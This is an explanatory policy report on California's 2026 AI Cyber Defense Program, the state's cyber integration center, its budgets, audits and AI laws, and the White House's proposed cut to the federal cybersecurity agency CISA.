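# California's AI Cyber Defense Program and the proposed cut to federal cybersecurity

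## What California announced, and who protects essential services

California's AI Cyber Defense Program is intended to use artificial intelligence to protect state computer systems, local governments and essential services such as water and power from hackers. Governor Gavin Newsom announced it on August 10, 2026, and directed state agencies to set it up inside the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), the state's hub for cyber threat information and incident response. *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026) contrasts the program with a White House budget request that would cut the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) by about $707 million. The request is a proposal and has no force until Congress appropriates the money.

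Gizmodo's headline, *California Building ‘AI Cyber Defense Fund’ to Protect Critical Infrastructure From Hackers*, called the program a "fund", but the article itself used the Governor's office's name, "AI Cyber Defense Program". In its release, the Governor's office promised local governments and utilities wider access to cyber defense tools. It named no sum for the program and offered no grants from it, so the word "fund" could mislead a city manager looking for money to apply for. Accounts of the program's legal form also differ. *New California AI Cyber Defense Program* (Hernandez, 2026), written for the association of California's special districts (local governments with a single job, such as supplying water), calls it an executive order. The Governor's office used that term for his earlier AI orders of 2023 and 2026, but this time wrote only that he was "directing" agencies to act.

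### Who runs critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger the public, such as water, power, transport and emergency communications. The federal legal definition, which dates from just after the September 11 attacks in 2001, covers systems and assets whose loss would have "a debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Federal agencies sort them into 16 sectors, including dams, hospitals, banks and farming. Deciding which assets qualify has been difficult. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security's database grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including some petting zoos. A later, stricter list had 1,404 entries in May 2021.

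Private companies own much of this infrastructure. Since 1998, federal policy has left each owner ultimately responsible for protecting its equipment, and has relied mostly on shared information, incentives and free help to get owners to do it.

Ownership of California's water systems is scattered. The state has about 7,300 public water systems, a term that includes privately owned systems serving the public. Of these, 226 supply 33 million people, according to Maven's Notebook's *Protecting public health* (2026). About 1,400 residential systems have fewer than 100 connections each, and many of those are run by small mutual companies or neighbors who share a well. Thousands more serve a single rural school, gas station or state park. A defense program that reached only those 226 systems would cover most Californians but leave out about 7,000 systems.

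Small water systems are hard to defend, partly because they have little money. Michelle Frederick, an official in the state's drinking water division, said that small systems increasingly struggle to keep up with water quality rules and commit the vast majority of violations. A large utility can spread the costs of compliance and security over many customers, but a system with 90 connections has too few to pay for a security engineer.

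Old equipment is another reason. Utilities have increasingly connected their operational technology (OT), the computers that control pumps, valves and switches, to devices that are on the internet. WaterISAC, an information-sharing body for water utilities, lists this in *GAO Report* among the problems that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has described in the water sector, along with aging infrastructure, staff shortages and thin security budgets. According to the policy site Legis1, CISA's regional staff told GAO in 2024 that utilities persistently neglect basic measures such as changing default passwords and keeping operating systems current.

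Many utilities may not know what equipment they have exposed to the internet. *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a security firm's study that found hundreds of industrial water controllers open to the internet. Contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities realizing it. The firm has a commercial interest in reporting such problems, but CISA's count supports its finding. *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed US water systems that attackers targeted through their controllers in July 2026.

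Outside help has so far reached few of them. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found security flaws at 277 water systems nationwide in 2025 and removed 350 flaws in all, according to WaterWorld's *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025* (2026). California alone has 26 times that number of water systems.

### The steps of an attack

In most attacks, the attacker finds a weakness, uses it to get in, moves from the first machine to others, and then does harm. Each stage has its own defense, and a defender who fails at one can still stop the attack at the next.

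This weakness, called a vulnerability, is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. Examples include a programming error that lets an outsider run commands and a factory password that nobody changed. The usual remedy for a programming error is a patch, an update from the manufacturer that removes the flaw. The 42% in Udinmwen's headline matters because those flaws have no patch, so a utility has to rely on the later defenses or replace the equipment. Even when a patch exists, installing it on a machine that runs a pump can mean stopping the pump.

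To use a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code or a method that takes advantage of it. A factory password only has to be typed in, but someone has to work out how to trigger a programming error, and that used to give defenders time to respond. The time to exploit is the time between a vulnerability becoming known and a working exploit existing. In the California Department of Technology's *Cal-Secure 2.0* (2026), the state's security roadmap, California's chief information officer and chief information security officer wrote that the time to exploit had "collapsed from months to hours". If they are right, a utility that installs patches once a month is exposed for most of the month.

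The next stage of an attack is entry, and the defense against it is hardening, which means removing the ways in. A remote attacker cannot log in to a controller that has no connection to the internet, whatever flaws it has. The EPA advises water systems to take OT off the public internet where they can, use strong passwords, and require a second proof of identity at login. It also advises them to keep a list of their equipment. A utility cannot disconnect a controller it does not know about, such as one a contractor plugged in.

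An attacker may still get in, perhaps through an email that a billing clerk opens. The clerk's computer is seldom the real target, so the attacker looks for a path from it to something more valuable. One defense is to separate the networks so that no path leads from the office to the pumps. The other is detection, which means watching traffic between machines for unusual activity, such as a billing computer trying to reach a valve.

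In the last stage, the attacker may steal records, change what a machine does, or install ransomware, malicious software that locks the victim out of its systems or data so that the attacker can demand payment. The defender can then only recover, by containing the intrusion, restoring systems from clean copies, and meanwhile keeping the service going by other means.

The damage depends largely on which computers the attacker reached. Office IT holds email, bills and personnel files, while operational technology (OT) controls the flow of water. *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2026) reports that attacks in recent years have forced dozens of water utilities to take systems offline, operate by hand, or suspend billing and customer accounts. Customers can still drink the water during a billing outage, though the outage is expensive for the utility. But office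 failures can be serious for a city. After an attack on August 7, 2026, Suisun City, in northern California, shut down its network and its council declared a local emergency.

An attack on operational technology (OT) can disrupt the service directly. In November 2023 a hacking group with ties to Iran broke into a Pennsylvania water system, and workers had to halt automated pumping at one station and run it manually. According to Legis1, ransomware has also forced utilities in California, New Jersey and Nevada back to manual operation. Running equipment by hand is a good fallback as long as a utility has enough staff who know how to do it, but the utilities with the weakest defenses also have the fewest staff.

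### Who helps, and who can give orders

California divides the work between a technology department and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which state law also puts in charge of Cal-CSIC. The version of that law passed as *Assembly Bill No. 979* (2025) directs Cal-CSIC to make cyber incidents less likely and less severe on both public and private networks. Cal-CSIC issues warnings, assesses risks to critical infrastructure and keeps a Cyber Incident Response Team. The law names 16 organizations with representatives there, including the Highway Patrol, the Military Department, the public universities, the utilities' emergency association and the FBI.

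The services Cal-CSIC offered in May 2026 cover nearly every stage of an attack. Its staff scan networks for vulnerabilities and carry out penetration tests, in which they attack the system themselves. They also monitor what an organization has exposed to the internet, search traffic records for signs of an intruder, and help to contain ransomware and restore systems. Organizations must request these services, and before a scan or test they must give written consent and supply the network addresses to be examined. A well-run utility can do that in an afternoon, but one that has lost track of its own controllers will supply an incomplete list, and the scan will miss the controllers that most need checking.

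The center also has less depth in OT than its mission suggests. The gaps listed in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* include incomplete coverage of the critical infrastructure sectors and the lack of an OT laboratory that represents all of them.

The California Department of Technology (CDT) is the body that can give orders, but only within state government. According to CDT, its Office of Information Security writes the security rules, checks that departments follow them, and can require an independent assessment or audit of any state entity. The law on state information security officers, reproduced by FindLaw, uses "state entity" to mean an executive branch body under the Governor's direct authority. A state audit covered by Industry Insider some years ago found that 108 bodies reported to CDT, and faulted the department for not yet having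 determined how secure they were as a group. CDT has no such authority over cities, counties, water districts or private utilities.

The main source of help at the national level is CISA, which Congress created in 2018 as part of the Department of Homeland Security. It coordinates the voluntary partnerships between government and industry in the 16 sectors. It has also offered infrastructure operators free vulnerability scanning and intrusion monitoring, and has sent them advisers from its regional offices. It mostly lacks the power to tell a utility or a state what to do. CISA can issue directives that require the repair of particular vulnerabilities, but they bind only federal agencies. Since 2021 it has been able to subpoena an internet provider to learn who owns a dangerously exposed system. It can then warn the owner, who decides what to do.

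CISA has had a limited regulatory role. Its inspectors enforced security standards at chemical plants until Congress let that program lapse in July 2023. Congress also put the agency in charge of a 2022 law on cyber incident reporting by infrastructure operators. GAO found in July 2024 that CISA had carried out 13 of the law's 25 requirements. Overall, a smaller CISA would mean less help for the utilities that ask for it, but legal requirements would change very little.

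The EPA leads cybersecurity for the water sector, with CISA as a partner, as GAO (2026) explained to Congress in May. The EPA tried to impose requirements by adding cybersecurity to sanitary surveys, the routine inspections of water systems. Opponents sued, arguing that the agency had skipped the proper procedure and exceeded its powers under the Safe Drinking Water Act, and the EPA withdrew the requirements in October 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents*.

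The other national body is the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a service run by a nonprofit for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Its analysts staff a security operations center around the clock. They warn members about stolen passwords and newly found vulnerabilities, block connections to known malicious sites, and help investigate break-ins when they have the capacity. Federal funding for it ended in late 2025, and Cal OES now pays for membership for any California public body that wants to join. In June 2026, *Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center Services for California Public Sector Entities* (Morimune and Stone, 2026) informed counties that Cal OES advised enrolling immediately.

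The free membership has conditions, which Cal OES lists in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Members must join the state's cybersecurity task force, assess their own defenses every year, and follow the state's Cal-Secure roadmap, starting with the basic protections. CDT could not have ordered a county to do any of this, so the free service gives the state some of the influence it lacks in law. Only public bodies qualify, which excludes a privately owned water company even though the state counts it as a public water system.

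## California's cyber center and AI laws before the program, 2018 to March 2026

Cal-CSIC is older than the AI program it now houses. In 2013 Governor Jerry Brown directed Cal OES to form a cybersecurity task force of officials, companies, academics and police, and in 2015 he set up the center by executive order. In 2018 the Legislature wrote the center and its duties into law with AB 2813.

The law did not provide lasting funding. Cal OES started the center by redirecting federal homeland security grants and state money, enough for about eight positions, according to its 2023–24 budget request. In 2020 the state approved 24 positions, but only for three years.

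Cal OES and three other agencies form the core of the center. The Highway Patrol provides officers who can gather evidence for criminal cases. The Military Department provides cyber specialists and sends reinforcements when an incident is too big for the regular staff. CDT manages the first response to incidents on the state government's network, while Cal-CSIC handles the complex ones and also helps organizations outside state government.

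### Budget, staff and workload

The same budget request gives figures for the center's first funded years. Budget figures cover the fiscal year that began in July of the year shown, and incident figures cover the calendar year.

| Year | Budget | Positions | Incidents | Subscribers to the daily threat report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $11.1 million | 24 | 126 | 487 |
| 2021 | $11.5 million | 24 | 460 | 854 |
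| 2022 | $11.5 million | 24 | No full-year count | 1,269 by mid-August |

The jump in incidents from 2020 to 2021 probably overstates the growth in attacks. The center only began hiring with its new funding in July 2020, and Cal OES acknowledged that it lacked thorough data from before 2021. More staff and better reporting would have raised the count even if the number of attacks had stayed the same. Ransomware was the most common type of incident in 2021, with 198 cases.

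Most of the 460 incidents also seem to have needed only analysis. For 2021, Cal OES listed 15 consultations after an incident, five incident responses, six cases that needed extra people from the Military Department, and four assessments, which makes 30 larger jobs. A response could occupy two or three people for up to three days, so a staff of 24 could not have handled many at once.

The center also did some preventive work. In 2021 it built a system to spot vulnerabilities in near real time, and Cal OES credits the system with catching 526 malicious events before a breach occurred. But demand for the center's help could be low. When it examined the election systems of all 58 counties for weaknesses, nine responded by asking for its services.

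Cal OES used this record to request $28.7 million a year and 40 positions. It argued that California had fewer than one cyber center employee per million residents, compared with about six in New Jersey and 19 in Wisconsin. Virginia and Washington had fewer staff per resident than California. Cal OES had an incentive to choose comparisons that supported its request, and the centers may not all do the same job.

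The state largely agreed to the request. Industry Insider reported that the 2023–24 budget gave Cal OES $23.2 million and 14 new positions for the center, with another $3.4 million and three positions for CDT's part. Both match what the agencies had sought. Much of the increase was for non-salary expenses. One part of the request, for $15.6 million a year, included $2.3 million for staff pay and benefits, $5.6 million for outside consultants and $4.9 million for information technology.

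A 2022 law, AB 2355, expanded Cal-CSIC's duties by requiring schools to report cyberattacks to the center. Cal OES and its partners asked for 17 more temporary positions and $5.4 million in the first year to carry out the law.

In return for the larger budget, the Legislature asked for a report on the center's spending and activities. The report, which Cal OES delivered in 2025, covers July 2023 to June 2024 but does not give total spending or the number of incidents. It describes progress on ten weaknesses that the center had identified in itself. Cal OES had filled 24 of its 26 positions at the center, after pausing hiring in the summer of 2024 while the state settled its budget. The center had published 111 threat advisories during the year, and its forensics laboratory, which examines hacked machines, was fully working and had supported federal investigations.

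Progress on infrastructure was slower. The OT laboratory was only partly working and had only older energy-sector equipment that one utility had donated. Cal OES still described building relationships with the water sector as a priority, which suggests the center still had few. By 2022 it had listed 1,309 critical infrastructure assets in the state, including 196 water and wastewater systems. The list leaves out nearly all of the state's small water systems.

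The center had not automated much of its work either, which matters for a program that is supposed to run on AI. It was installing software to automate routine steps in responding to incidents, and had a tool that searches for state and local systems exposed to the internet. But Cal OES wrote that an organization needs settled procedures before it can automate them, and that the center was still settling its own. Officials had not finished a planned statewide scorecard of cyber risk because they had not yet combined the state's security assessment results with data from the scanning tool. AI tools can work through scan results faster than people can, but they would have had the same incomplete information about which systems needed defending.

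### The 2021 plan and the 80 percent claim

While Cal-CSIC was growing, the state also tried to strengthen its own departments' defenses. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Newsom Administration Announces First Multi-year Cybersecurity Roadmap* (2021) introduced Cal-Secure, a plan for the executive branch built around people, process and technology. The California Department of Technology's *Cal-Secure* (2021) set out 15 initiatives over five years, such as building a supply of trained staff and modernizing how the state buys security products. It also lists 29 technical capabilities for departments to adopt, divided into five groups, with one group due each year.

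Cal OES's *Summary of Progress on the Cal-Secure Multi-Year Horizon Roadmap* (2025) gives the average share of each group that departments had implemented by June 2024.

| Group | Due | Examples | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021–22 | Blocking malicious software, second proof of identity at login | 89% |
| 2 | 2022–23 | Keeping a list of equipment, installing patches | 81% |
| 3 | 2023–24 | Securing OT, preventing data leaks | 73% |
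| 4 | 2024–25 | Disaster recovery, checking software suppliers | 62% |
| 5 | 2025–26 | Encryption, detecting insider threats | 64% |

In July 2026 the California Department of Technology reported in Cal-Secure 2.0, the successor to the 2021 plan, that departments had reached "over 80% completion on all 4" of the capability priorities. It linked the result to more than $1 billion invested since 2019–20. The 2021 plan had five groups of capabilities, so the claim leaves one out, possibly the fifth, whose scheduled year had only just ended.

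The claim is plausible for the other four. Group 4, which had the furthest to go, rose by nine percentage points in 2023–24, and two more years at that pace would have brought it to 80%. The state's chief information security officer had set 80% as the minimum and 90% as the better target.

Completion, however, means only that a department has a capability in some form. The figures don't measure how well the capability works or how much of the department it covers. They come partly from departments' descriptions of themselves in surveys and partly from audits and assessments done every two years. Between those checks, the state assumes that nothing has changed. A small board or commission inside a larger agency is given the agency's score.

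The independent security assessment, which every department under the Governor must undergo every two years, is a better test of quality. A team from the Military Department examines the defenses, and a separate team tries to break in. The average score rose from 55 out of 100 in 2021–22 to 63 the next year and 69 in 2023–24. CDT changes the criteria as threats change, so the years are not strictly comparable, but the trend is encouraging. Cal OES described 69 as close to "moderate maturity". CDT's audits of policies and procedures gave a weaker result, an average of 1.85 out of 4, below the state's minimum goal of 2.

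Some areas were also weaker than the averages suggest. In June 2024 departments had implemented 56% of OT security, 47% of data leak prevention and 34% of the checks on software suppliers. The OT figure is important because the state runs such equipment itself. It operates 138 drinking water systems, at places such as prisons, parks and fire facilities. Even group 2, which passed the 80% mark, included equipment inventories at 72% and control of administrator accounts at 70%. Attackers value administrator accounts because whoever holds one can usually move through the rest of a network.

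In CDT's survey, 80% of departments named staffing as an obstacle, more than named any other, and 68% named their budgets. Small departments struggle most. Departments pay for their own assessments, which cost $104,000 on average and about $33,000 even for a body with 50 computers. To help, CDT has lent small departments a part-time security chief, a service that had closed more than 400 critical gaps by early 2025.

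The Legislature had asked for each department's progress, but Cal OES and CDT withheld it. That decision is reasonable because a list of the weakest departments would help an attacker, but it means outsiders can't check the average. Industry Insider also reported a claim by officials that more than 80% of departments had exceeded Cal-Secure's baseline standards. That claim is not interchangeable with the 80% claim from 2026, which concerns capabilities rather than departments.

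The percentages also exclude state bodies outside the Governor's direct authority, which certify their own compliance. The California Department of Technology's *Security Summary Report on Self Certification Compliance 2026* (2026) identified 24 such bodies. Only 15 had sent their certifications, and 11 had sent independent assessments. Those assessments found continued use of unsupported systems and inconsistent handling of vulnerabilities. Industry Insider reported that the state's Legislative Analyst found many of these bodies used Cal-CSIC's threat information, for example to block malicious internet addresses, but only some had sought its guidance. The percentages do not cover cities, counties or utilities either, though the AI Cyber Defense Program is meant to protect them.

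The State Auditor, who works independently of the Governor, has been more critical. Techwire's *Auditor faults CDT over security project approval process* quotes a finding that departments' average security scores were "nearly unchanged between 2018 and 2020". CDT replied that it had cut the average number of high-risk vulnerabilities in key systems by 40% in two years. The California State Auditor (2022) then examined CDT's oversight of information security as one of the state's high-risk issues. In its response, which Industry Insider covered, CDT cited Cal-Secure and defended putting defense against live threats ahead of compliance audits.

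That argument has some merit, since an audit does not stop an intruder. But audits are also how CDT learns which departments are exposed, and the problem has persisted beyond the early years of the first Cal-Secure plan. In December 2025 the California State Auditor (2025) again listed both information security and CDT among the high-risk issues. Some state bodies still "fall short of minimum standards for information security", according to the audit, as quoted in the San Bernardino County Sentinel's *State Auditor* (2025). Even with rising averages, the weakest departments can remain easy targets, and attackers are free to choose them. These audits covered CDT and the departments it oversees, so they provide little evidence of how well Cal-CSIC does its job.

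### What the AI measures require

The center took on new work under California's AI rules starting in 2023. That September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23 on generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. Most of the order concerned the state's own use of the technology, including buying it and training employees. It also directed state agencies to jointly analyze how generative AI could threaten California's energy infrastructure.

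A small team does this kind of analysis. In its 2025 report, Cal OES estimated that the existing requirements to study generative AI threats would alone require the center to triple its intelligence output. To get outside help, the center revived the infrastructure subcommittee of the state's cybersecurity task force and had it work on the risks of generative AI. The task force had grown from 450 members to more than 1,400, many from private industry.

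SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. These include a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule. Cal OES receives the reports through a confidential portal on Cal-CSIC's web page. The public can also use the portal.

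SB 53 could give the state early notice of a dangerous model. It is less useful to someone defending a water plant, because it deals with the dangers of AI developers' own systems. The law does not require a company to tell Cal OES if its model finds a flaw in a pump controller.

AB 979, which Newsom approved on October 3, 2025, requires Cal-CSIC to write a California AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook by January 1, 2027, in consultation with CDT's Office of Information Security and the Government Operations Agency. The playbook will set out procedures for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities between AI companies and the people who defend computer systems. It is modeled on a federal playbook that CISA's partnership with industry published in January 2025. Sharing under the federal playbook is voluntary.

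California's version has to be stricter in one respect. Under the text the Legislature passed, the playbook must require state contractors and vendors of AI services to report the threats and vulnerabilities they know of in the services they sell to the state. For example, if a company learns that outsiders can trick a chatbot it sold to a state department into revealing records, the playbook should oblige the company to tell a designated state body. Other organizations, including AI developers with no state contract, may take part voluntarily.

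The law also makes confidential the details of threats and defenses that companies share through the playbook. The state may pass them only to state employees and contractors it has approved as needing them. Existing exemptions from public records law also apply. Companies have good reason to want this protection, since attackers can exploit a published flaw. A vendor that fears publicity may also delay reporting a flaw for as long as it can.

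An engineer at a city water department is neither a state employee nor, usually, a state contractor. Read literally, the law would stop Cal-CSIC from passing on to that engineer a warning it received through the playbook, even if the city used the same product. The center could still send warnings based on other sources. But the new program is meant to protect local bodies and private companies too, so the playbook will need to provide a lawful way to share such warnings with them.

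Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin introduced the bill in February 2025 under the general title "Artificial intelligence", and the March version named Cal-CSIC in its title. The April version set a deadline of July 1, 2026, for the playbook. The bill passed two Senate policy committees with no votes against. On August 29, 2025, the California Senate Committee on Appropriations recorded an amendment that moved the deadline to January 1, 2027. The original deadline fell before Newsom announced the AI Cyber Defense Program, but the new one meant that the center had to prepare the playbook and the program in the same months.

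AB 979 also produced a rare public estimate of what AI work at Cal-CSIC costs. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 979 (Irwin)* (2025) gives Cal OES's estimate of about $713,000 in the first year and $463,000 a year after that until the playbook is finished. The money would cover, among other things, two temporary employees with the technical AI knowledge to write the playbook. The later deadline did not change the estimate, and the bill appropriated no money.

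The first-year figure equals about 2.5% of the $28.7 million a year that the center's partners had requested in 2023. That money pays only for a document. A program that searches for vulnerabilities across state and local networks would also need AI models, the computing power to run them, and engineers to fix whatever the models find, so the playbook's cost is better treated as a minimum for the program's budget than as an estimate of it. Cal OES requested a similar amount for another planning job, carrying out SB 892, a 2022 law on cybersecurity in the water and food sectors. It asked for $531,000 for the first year and $280,000 for the second.

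In March 2026 Newsom signed another order, N-5-26, on how the state buys AI. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California launches next phase of state cybersecurity plan* (2026) describes the 2023 and 2026 orders together as promoting responsible adoption and purchasing of AI while protecting privacy and civil liberties. Purchasing matters for security because it gives the state its greatest leverage over AI companies. AB 979's mandatory reporting applies only to companies that do business with the state, and a purchasing contract is a natural place to specify what they must report and how quickly.

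Expertise was still scarce. Cal OES had expected to need two temporary specialists for the playbook alone. In July 2026, a month before the Governor's directive, the state placed AI science advisers at Cal OES and CDT.

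## Federal cyber support for states and the proposed $707 million cut, 2025 to December 2026

While Cal-CSIC was growing, California's cities and utilities could also ask the federal government for free help. That help has shrunk since 2025. CISA has lost about a third of its staff, and Congress has reduced the agency's budget. The White House has requested a further cut, the $707 million that the Governor cited, but Congress has not adopted it.

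A federal fiscal year starts on October 1 of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026. Congress finished the fiscal 2026 budget for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, so late that the White House had already published its 2027 request.

### CISA's money and staff since 2025

The totals below come from the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026).

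| Fiscal year | White House request | Enacted by Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Not given | $2.873 billion |
| 2026 | $2.378 billion | $2.605 billion |
| 2027 | $2.487 billion | No full-year budget by early December 2026 |

The 2026 budget request would have cut CISA's funding by $495 million. It would also have reduced the agency's funded positions from about 3,732 to 2,649, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). Hundreds of employees had already left when DHS published those details in May 2025.

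House and Senate negotiators accepted a little more than half of the cut in January 2026, when they agreed on a bill with $2.6 billion for CISA. That was $268 million below the 2025 level and $227 million above the request, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Homeland Security*. The bill set aside $20 million to hire people for critical positions. In a statement attached to the agreement, negotiators told CISA not to cut so many staff that it could no longer carry out its legal duties, according to Nextgov's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain 'sufficient' staffing levels* (2026).

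The agreement then stalled in a dispute over immigration enforcement. DHS had no regular funding from February 14 to April 30, 2026, a record shutdown, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*. Congress ended the shutdown by enacting the 2026 budget, including the $2.605 billion for CISA.

CISA's staff shrank much faster than its budget. The agency employed 3,395 people in September 2024, 3,178 a year later and 2,285 at the end of March 2026. That is a drop of about a third, and about 80% of it came in the final six months. Congress cut the agency's funding by only 9% between 2025 and 2026, so a lack of appropriations cannot explain most of the departures. The administration had set out to shrink the agency through layoffs and by encouraging people to leave, and two long funding lapses in those six months probably made it harder to keep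 the remaining staff.

CISA's free services for a California water district depend on people to run the scans, interpret the results and visit the site. Whatever Congress decides about 2027, the agency already has far fewer of these people than it had two years ago.

### What the 2027 request would cut

On April 3, 2026, the White House asked Congress for $2.487 billion for CISA and 2,865 funded positions, 867 fewer than in 2025. *Department of Homeland Security*, a chapter of the White House's 2027 budget, lists a $707 million cut to the agency. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Overview* itemizes four major reductions totaling $705.8 million. The overview counts staff in full-time equivalents, each equal to one person working full time for a year.

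| Reduction | Amount | Full-time equivalents | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiencies and optimization | $599.7 million | 953 | Vacant positions, contracts, outreach offices, bombing prevention, part of regional operations |
| Election security | $39.6 million | 14 | Advisers in ten regions, support for an election information-sharing center |
| Chemical security | $35.1 million | 194 | Inspectors, headquarters staff, a voluntary program for chemical plants |
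| National Risk Management Center | $31.4 million | 19 | Planning and coordination of work on national risks |

The vaguest item makes up 85% of the total. In CISA's more detailed budget documents, Cybersecurity Dive found several cuts that local governments and utilities would notice. Regional operations would lose $42 million and 71 of the field advisers who help these organizations strengthen their defenses. Training for outside partners would lose $45 million, and CISA said it would direct people to other free resources.

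CISA would also cut $19.3 million from the team that performs penetration tests for infrastructure operators. The agency expects this to reduce the number of tests by about 60%, or potentially 240 fewer tests. That implies the total nationwide would fall from roughly 400 a year to 160. California alone has thousands of water systems, so very few of them get such a test even now. The cut would most hurt utilities that can't afford to hire a private tester.

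The proposal would also cut the budget of CyberSentry, a program that places sensors on the networks of participating infrastructure companies to detect intruders, by 75%. CISA called the program "a key capability" and said better technology would let it spend less. This may be true, but if the technology saves less than expected, the program would have little money to make up the difference. CISA would also stop developing shared security services for critical infrastructure, which might have suited small utilities that can't afford their own.

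Some of the other cuts would have less effect than their size suggests. CISA wants to eliminate 301 positions already vacant after layoffs and voluntary departures, and says none were critical to its mission. The chemical security program had already lapsed. The request would also close most of the Stakeholder Engagement Division, which runs CISA's partnerships with industry, other governments and foreign agencies. According to MeriTalk, CISA argued that this would focus resources on its formal duties toward the infrastructure sectors. The administration had already shut some of the offices proposed for closure, so the request would make permanent a loss that partners had already felt.

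### What the request would add

The largest addition is $325.1 million for CISA to take over programs from the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, the part of DHS concerned with chemical, biological and nuclear threats. CISA has not done this work before, and the money would raise its total budget without paying for any cyber defense.

The smaller additions are more relevant to the states. The request includes $24.4 million for 137 critical positions, $20.4 million for tools to protect CISA's own systems, and $5.1 million for state coordinators, its liaisons with state governments. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA would hire 50 junior coordinators to assist the existing ones, plus three for US territories. California would presumably get one of the 50, who would help Cal-CSIC. But a liaison in the state capital would be a poor replacement for advisers who visit utilities.

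The proposal would, however, give CISA $66 million more to buy equipment and software for the program that monitors federal civilian agencies' computers.

Nextgov's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) describes two more increases that concern California. About $4.9 million would pay for cybersecurity and incident planning for the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics, including exercises and drone threat assessments. CISA would also spend more to carry out the 2022 incident reporting law. The law's final rule, delayed by the spring shutdown, will require infrastructure operators to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

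### Where "about 30%" comes from

News reports put the proposed cut at $707 million, $386 million or $361 million. All three figures are correct, and the DHS overview shows that they measure different things. The $707 million counts reductions and ignores additions. The $386 million is the net change for all of CISA, and the $361 million is the net change in its operations and support account, which pays for staff and day-to-day work. This explanation is simpler than the one suggested in CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026), that the budget documents might be using different starting points.

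The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom described the proposed $707 million cut as "about a 30% reduction from earlier funding levels" but did not specify those levels. If the cut is exactly 30%, earlier funding was $2.36 billion. The table compares four possible baselines.

| Baseline | Amount | $707 million as a share | Net change under the 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency, enacted 2025 | $2.873 billion | 24.6% | Down 13.4% |
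| Whole agency, enacted 2026 | $2.605 billion | 27.1% | Down 4.5% |
| Operations and support account, 2025 | $2.383 billion | 29.7% | Down 15.1% |
| Whole agency, requested for 2026 | $2.378 billion | 29.7% | Up 4.6% |

The proposed $707 million cut is 29.7% of either CISA's operations account or the 2026 request. The operations account is more likely to be the baseline, because CISA received that money. Congress never adopted the 2026 request, so it was not a "funding level". With either baseline, 30% overstates the share of CISA's whole budget that the White House wanted to cut.

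The baseline for the proposed $707 million cut was also out of date by August. Congress had not passed the 2026 budget when the White House wrote its request, so the White House measured its cuts from the last continuing resolution, which held CISA at its 2025 level. Congress enacted a lower amount on April 30, so part of the reduction from 2025 was already law when Newsom cited the $707 million.

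The request is only 4.5% below CISA's 2026 budget, but that figure understates the cut to the rest of the agency because the request includes $325.1 million for the weapons office. Without that money, the request leaves $2.162 billion for everything else CISA does. This is $711 million (25%) less than in 2025, which is very close to the White House's own figure, and $443 million (17%) less than in 2026. The 2026 comparison assumes that CISA's budget that year included nothing for the weapons office. That seems right, since Congress moved the office's work to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and other parts of DHS that year.

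The 17% figure is probably the best single measure of the change if Congress adopted the request in full. That is a large cut, but a little over half the size the Governor's wording suggests.

Some coverage made the drop look larger. The Next Web's *Trump’s FY27 budget would cut $700M from CISA and kill election security* (2026) reported that CISA's operating budget would fall from about $3 billion to roughly $2 billion. The $2 billion figure matches the operations account alone, and the $3 billion figure is close to the whole agency's total.

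### The White House's reasons and the replies

The White House says the cut would return CISA to its core mission of defending federal networks and making critical infrastructure more secure and resilient. It accuses the agency of having been "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems", and of using its anti-misinformation programs and outreach offices to suppress Americans' protected speech and target the President. It also accuses CISA of poor management, self-promotion, and duplicating state and federal programs, such as those on school safety.

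The conflict goes back to the 2020 election. CISA's director at the time, Chris Krebs, said publicly that the vote had been secure, and President Trump dismissed him. In 2025 Trump ordered a federal investigation into Krebs's time at the agency.

CISA said during the Biden administration that it had never had a censorship program and that it had ended its work on misinformation. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the top Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop that CISA was spending $2 million on countering information operations as of 2023, and that congressional Republicans had asked for that work during Trump's first term. If his figure is right, the disputed work cost about 0.3% of the $707 million. The entire election security program accounts for less than 6%. Even if everything the White House says about CISA's past conduct is true, it doesn't explain most of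 the cut.

The argument about waste is stronger. Few people would defend paying for inspectors who have no authority to inspect, and an agency that has worked without 301 positions may not need all of them. However, CyberScoop found that the White House had reused its wording from the previous year's budget and again promised to end programs that CISA had already closed. This makes it harder to believe that the White House based its request on a new review of the agency's current work.

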